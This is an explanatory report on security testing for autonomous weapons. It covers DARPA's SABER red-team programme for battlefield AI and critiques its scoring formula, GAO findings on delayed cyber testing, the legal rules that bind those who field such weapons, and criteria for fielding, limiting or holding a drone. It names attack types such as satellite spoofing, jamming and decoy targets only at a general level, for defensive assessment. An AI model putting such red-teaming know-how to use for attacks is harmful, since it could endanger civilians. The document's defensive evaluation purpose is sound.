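The 2026 manual requires testers to assess what happens when an enemy exploits several weaknesses at once, including across different systems on one platform. It also covers cascading effects, in which one failure causes the next. If testing the whole chain of an attack would be too dangerous, testers may divide it into separate events and combine the data as if they came from a single event.

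That is sound only if each event starts where the previous one ended. The red team in the HACMS helicopter trial did this by starting with full control of the camera computer, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. If every event starts with a healthy weapon and an alert crew, later analysis cannot recover the interactions.

### SABER: a red team for AI on the battlefield

These procedures grew out of testing conventional software. Bastian's 2025 slides for SABER, DARPA's programme to build a red team for military AI, start from the premise that the operational risks of such AI are unknown. According to the slides, security testing for AI stops after the third of the six phases of cyber testing. Even in those first three phases, testers have only conceptualised the requirements and the attack surface, and they look for vulnerabilities in isolation. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling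 the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian adds that people have concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and links around it, which are among DARPA's eight entry points.

SABER is meant to test whether a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI models, cyber intrusions and electronic warfare can assess a weapon better than a team without those techniques. After four months of planning, the programme spends nine months on an autonomous ground vehicle and then nine on a drone with rotors. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

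According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the first mainly establishes a baseline. The red team's information about the target ranges from full knowledge to almost none, which should show how much a captured drone or a stolen file would help an enemy. The red team must also consider several sensors together.

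SABER rates the red team with a single score:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The three weights θ add up to 1 and set how much each factor counts. A red team scores higher if it does more damage, works faster or spends less.

Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 12, so P = 0.6. With T = 0.5, C = 0.2 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

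R = 1 / (0.30 + 0.125 + 0.05) = 1 / 0.475 ≈ 2.1.

If a better attack slows the vehicle to 8 kilometres an hour, P falls to 0.4 and

R = 1 / (0.20 + 0.125 + 0.05) = 1 / 0.375 ≈ 2.7.

That is an improvement of about 27%. The programme requires 20% over the baseline by the third experiment, with a goal of 40% by the fourth.

The red team could also raise its score to 2.7 by cutting T from 0.5 to 0.1, without slowing the vehicle any further. A commander would care a great deal whether an attack was more damaging or faster, so an assessor should ask for P, T and C separately.

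The slides also call 1/R a stand-in for security risk, but 1/R gets smaller as attacks become more damaging, quicker and cheaper. It is closer to a measure of how well the system resists the particular red team that tested it, so a weapon can get a reassuring score because that team was unskilled.

For the drone exercise, the formula works only if P compares success rates, but the slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Suppose the drone normally completes 90% of its missions and an attack reduces this to 36%. Comparing success rates correctly gives P = 36 / 90 = 0.4, while using the failure rate under attack gives P = 64 / 90 = 0.71. An attack with no effect would leave the failure rate at 10%, so P would be 10 / 90 = 0.11. With the other values unchanged, the harmless attack would score 4.3 and the damaging one 1.9. The testers presumably intend to compare success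 rates, but anyone who receives a SABER score for a drone should confirm this.

Even a correct score can miss the failures that matter most in a weapon. A ground vehicle that drives to the wrong village at full speed has P = 1, the same score it would get if nothing had gone wrong. For an armed drone, returning without striking and hitting a bus both count as mission failures, so an assessor needs to count missed targets and wrongful strikes separately.

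SABER's scope is narrow in other ways too. DARPA assumes that the vehicles operate independently, without swarming, and that a human is on the loop. The programme excludes language models and does not develop defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the system's owners. SABER uses cyber intrusions only to affect the AI, so its results would complement the six phases but not replace them.

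The programme has not run long enough to answer its research question. On 4 May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in its field tests. The announcement reports no results. If the programme's two years started with that contract, the first ground experiment would fall around October 2026 and the drone exercise would end in early 2028. For now, an assessor can copy SABER's method but should not assume that someone else has measured the risk.

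### Programmes that test late or not at all

Good procedures protect a weapon only if its programme office follows them before making important decisions. GAO asked 19 rapid-prototyping programmes, which are supposed to produce a working prototype within five years, about their key cyber assessments. Only four had completed them, or planned to, before moving on to the next stage of acquisition. A year earlier, the figure was three of 12. Both groups are small, so the drop from 25% to 21% is weak evidence of a trend, but in both years most of these programmes left the recommended tests until later or omitted them. The number of major programmes that completed their assessments on time also fell from the previous year.

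GAO judged the programmes against the 2020 guidebook because most of its work came before the 2026 manual. GAO's count measures the timing of tests, not their quality. Some of the others planned cyber tests later than recommended, which is better than not testing but leaves less time and money for repairs. For example, the programme office for the B-52 bomber's new radar plans two key cyber tests for after production starts, when several aircraft may already have a design flaw.

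GAO also reviewed the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which independently judges whether new weapons work. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises the findings, which GAO released on 30 June. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 civilian positions to 30. The number had recovered to 45 by September. The office's programme count fell from 265 to 173 in a year, although some programmes left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 rapid programmes.

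Staff told GAO that they now covered more weapons, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. That gap is particularly serious for autonomous weapons, which depend on satellite signals and radio links. But the office did set up new cyber and space units, and it staffed them faster than most of its other parts. GAO warned that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify any that had.

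Hegseth defends the general policy by saying that the Pentagon means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". There is a good case for speed. Major US programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and soldiers who lack a weapon they need may die while its developers perfect it. Delay can also make a weapon less secure, because its recogniser may not recognise vehicles that have been repainted since it was trained, and more flaws in its software become publicly known as the software ages.

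But security tests are not the main cause of the delays GAO describes. Since 2018, 18 of 40 rapid programmes have started with several technologies that were not ready. The B-52 radar programme plans to start production nearly 31 months late, which its officials blame on long waits for radars, late deliveries of laboratory parts and installation kits that were more complex than expected. Some cyber tests could have taken place during that time. Early testing can also save time, because a parser is easier to change in a prototype than in 500 sealed drones. The argument for speed therefore supports testing earlier and in smaller steps, and fielding a limited version first, but it does not justify leaving out the adversarial tests.

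### Legal duties and whom they bind

Several rules bear on the decision to field an autonomous weapon, but they bind different people, and some are not law.

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, before development and again before fielding. The directive binds the Pentagon's organisations, and the government can rewrite it without a treaty or a vote in Congress. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, so an assessor should check which text applies on the day of the decision.

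The 2026 test manual also binds the Pentagon's organisations. It applies to manufacturers only through their contracts, so if the contracting officer leaves out a requirement, it may be impossible to enforce later.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons and determine whether their use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified it. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the duty is also part of customary law, which would bind other states as well. States outside the protocol must still judge a weapon against the laws that do bind them, but CCDCOE adds that it is unsettled whether they must do so in a formal review.

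An autonomous weapon can change after its legal review. Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* includes modified weapons among those whose legality a state must determine. Adding a new type of target to the target library needs legal review, though correcting a spelling mistake on a screen hardly does. The reviewers should also see the red team's results. If they consider only how the drone behaves in normal use, they may approve a weapon that an enemy can easily turn on civilians.

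A lawful weapon can still be unlawful to use in a particular place. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take precautions, which include verifying the target and choosing suitable means. Article 57 of the same protocol sets out these duties most fully. A commander who knows that the enemy is falsifying satellite signals near a town would struggle to justify using a drone that relies on those signals to avoid the town.

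In November 2019 governments endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons that UN experts had drawn up. Under one of them, which the Leiden University thesis *Weaponssecurity, comply or explain* discusses, states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards that include cybersecurity "against hacking or data spoofing". The principle is not legally binding, and a government could satisfy its wording by considering the safeguards and rejecting them. The thesis calls for international standards because states might otherwise rush to acquire weapons without adequate protection.

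A 2025 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* argued that states have a duty to secure their weapons. Existing rules offer some support, because a state must respect the laws of war and take feasible precautions, and it cannot reliably do either with a weapon that an enemy can redirect. But no treaty provision spells out the duty or specifies how much security is enough. Governments also disagree about duties of diligence in cyberspace generally. Argentina told a UN working group in 2020 that international law imposed no such duty for cybersecurity. An assessor can use the article's argument to support a demand for better protection, but should not present it as settled law.

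More definite rules may follow. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The decision creates no new duty for anyone fielding a weapon now.

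| Rule | Whom it binds today | What the assessor should have on file |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's organisations | The required approvals for this version and use |
| 2026 cyber test manual | The same organisations; makers through their contracts | Test plans, results and proof of repairs |
| Article 36 review | States that have joined Additional Protocol I; others only if it is customary law | A legal opinion that takes account of attacks and updates |
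| Precautions in attack | Those who plan, decide on or carry out attacks | Instructions on where and when not to use the weapon |
| 2019 guiding principle | Nobody, as a matter of law | A record of the safeguards considered |
| November 2026 decision | Nobody yet | A plan to review the weapon if new rules take effect |

### Field, field with limits, or hold

None of these rules sets a pass mark for security. The owner should set one in writing before the red team starts, because lowering the standard is tempting once a popular weapon has failed it.

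| Decision | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Field | A red team has tried the likely combinations of attacks against a trained crew and the exact version that will be used; wrongful strikes stayed below the agreed rate; the required legal review and approvals cover the planned use; the owner can find out what each weapon hit and stop the rest |
| Field with limits | Tests found weaknesses, but also showed that specific limits keep the possible harm acceptable, and that the enemy cannot remove those limits with the same attack |
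| Hold | An attack within the enemy's reach can cause a wrongful strike that nobody can stop; or nobody has tested an important input; or the owner could not detect a wrongful strike |

Missing evidence counts against fielding. Otherwise a maker could improve its chances by testing less.

The agreed rate determines how many flights the testers need. If the true rate of wrongful strikes under a particular attack were 5%, the chance of seeing none in 59 flights would be

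0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5%.

If a weapon completes 59 test flights without a wrongful strike, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate of wrongful strikes is below 5% per flight. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 such flights. One wrongful strike in 59 flights raises the upper limit from 5% to about 8%.

With a limit of 5%, if a crew launches five drones under that attack and they fail independently, the chance of at least one wrongful strike could be as high as 23%. With a limit of 1%, it could be as high as about 5%. Fifty-nine clean flights might therefore be enough for a naval exercise area, but not for a valley with villages. Simulations can add many more trials at low cost, if real flights have shown that the simulator is accurate for that attack. The numbers apply only to attacks that the red team tried.

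In its most dangerous configuration, the example drone attacks unless it receives an abort order, and it carries on if it loses the link. The decision is to hold it back from use, even if its average accuracy improves, because jamming, false satellite signals and a dummy truck can together make it strike a village without anyone being able to stop it.

Suppose the maker then requires a current permission to strike and adds a position check that does not depend on satellites and a simple timer that starts at launch. The red team repeats the combined attack 59 times and causes no wrongful strike, but it finds that the position check fails in snow. The owner could field this version but ban its use over snow or near towns, and launch it in batches of five, checking the results of each batch before launching the next. The owner could lift the snow ban only after the maker fixes the fault and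 the weapon passes the same test in winter.

If troops urgently need the drone before the tests are complete, the owner can field it in a mode that requires a person to approve each attack. This counts as a limit only if no mission file, update or radio message can switch the drone to another mode during the mission. The crew must also have shown in trials that they reject bad targets.

The decision to field a weapon is valid only while the conditions that supported it remain. The 2026 manual lists changes that testers must assess for their effect on risk, including new software or components, newly discovered vulnerabilities, new enemy techniques and changes to the mission. An owner can turn such a list into instructions before the first launch.

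| What happens | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| A drone strikes outside its permitted area or hits a type of object that is not in its target library | Grounds every drone with the same software |
| Someone may have stolen a signing key, or a drone's files differ from the approved copies for no known reason | Grounds the affected drones and checks their memory directly |
| The enemy jams or spoofs the drones in a way that they fail to detect | Stops launches in that area and repeats the combined tests |
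| The enemy recovers an intact drone | Replaces any keys it shared with others and tests what the enemy could learn from its recogniser |
| A supplier announces a serious flaw or withdraws a service | Finds the affected drones and restricts or grounds them until a repair passes its tests |
| The maker changes the flight code, recogniser or a critical part | Tests the new version before using it with a warhead |
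| Commanders want to use the drones in new terrain or against new targets | Reviews the limits and the legal opinion again |

The owner should name an officer who can ground the fleet without asking permission. The owner should also rehearse the grounding order, including at night while that officer is asleep, and measure how long the last crew takes to stop launching.

Someone also has to notice when a strike is wrongful. A loitering munition destroys most of the evidence when it strikes, so the crew needs another source, such as a second drone that films the impact, and someone has to compare the film with the mission order. If the owner cannot arrange this, the weapon should stay on hold, because repeated wrongful strikes could look like successes.
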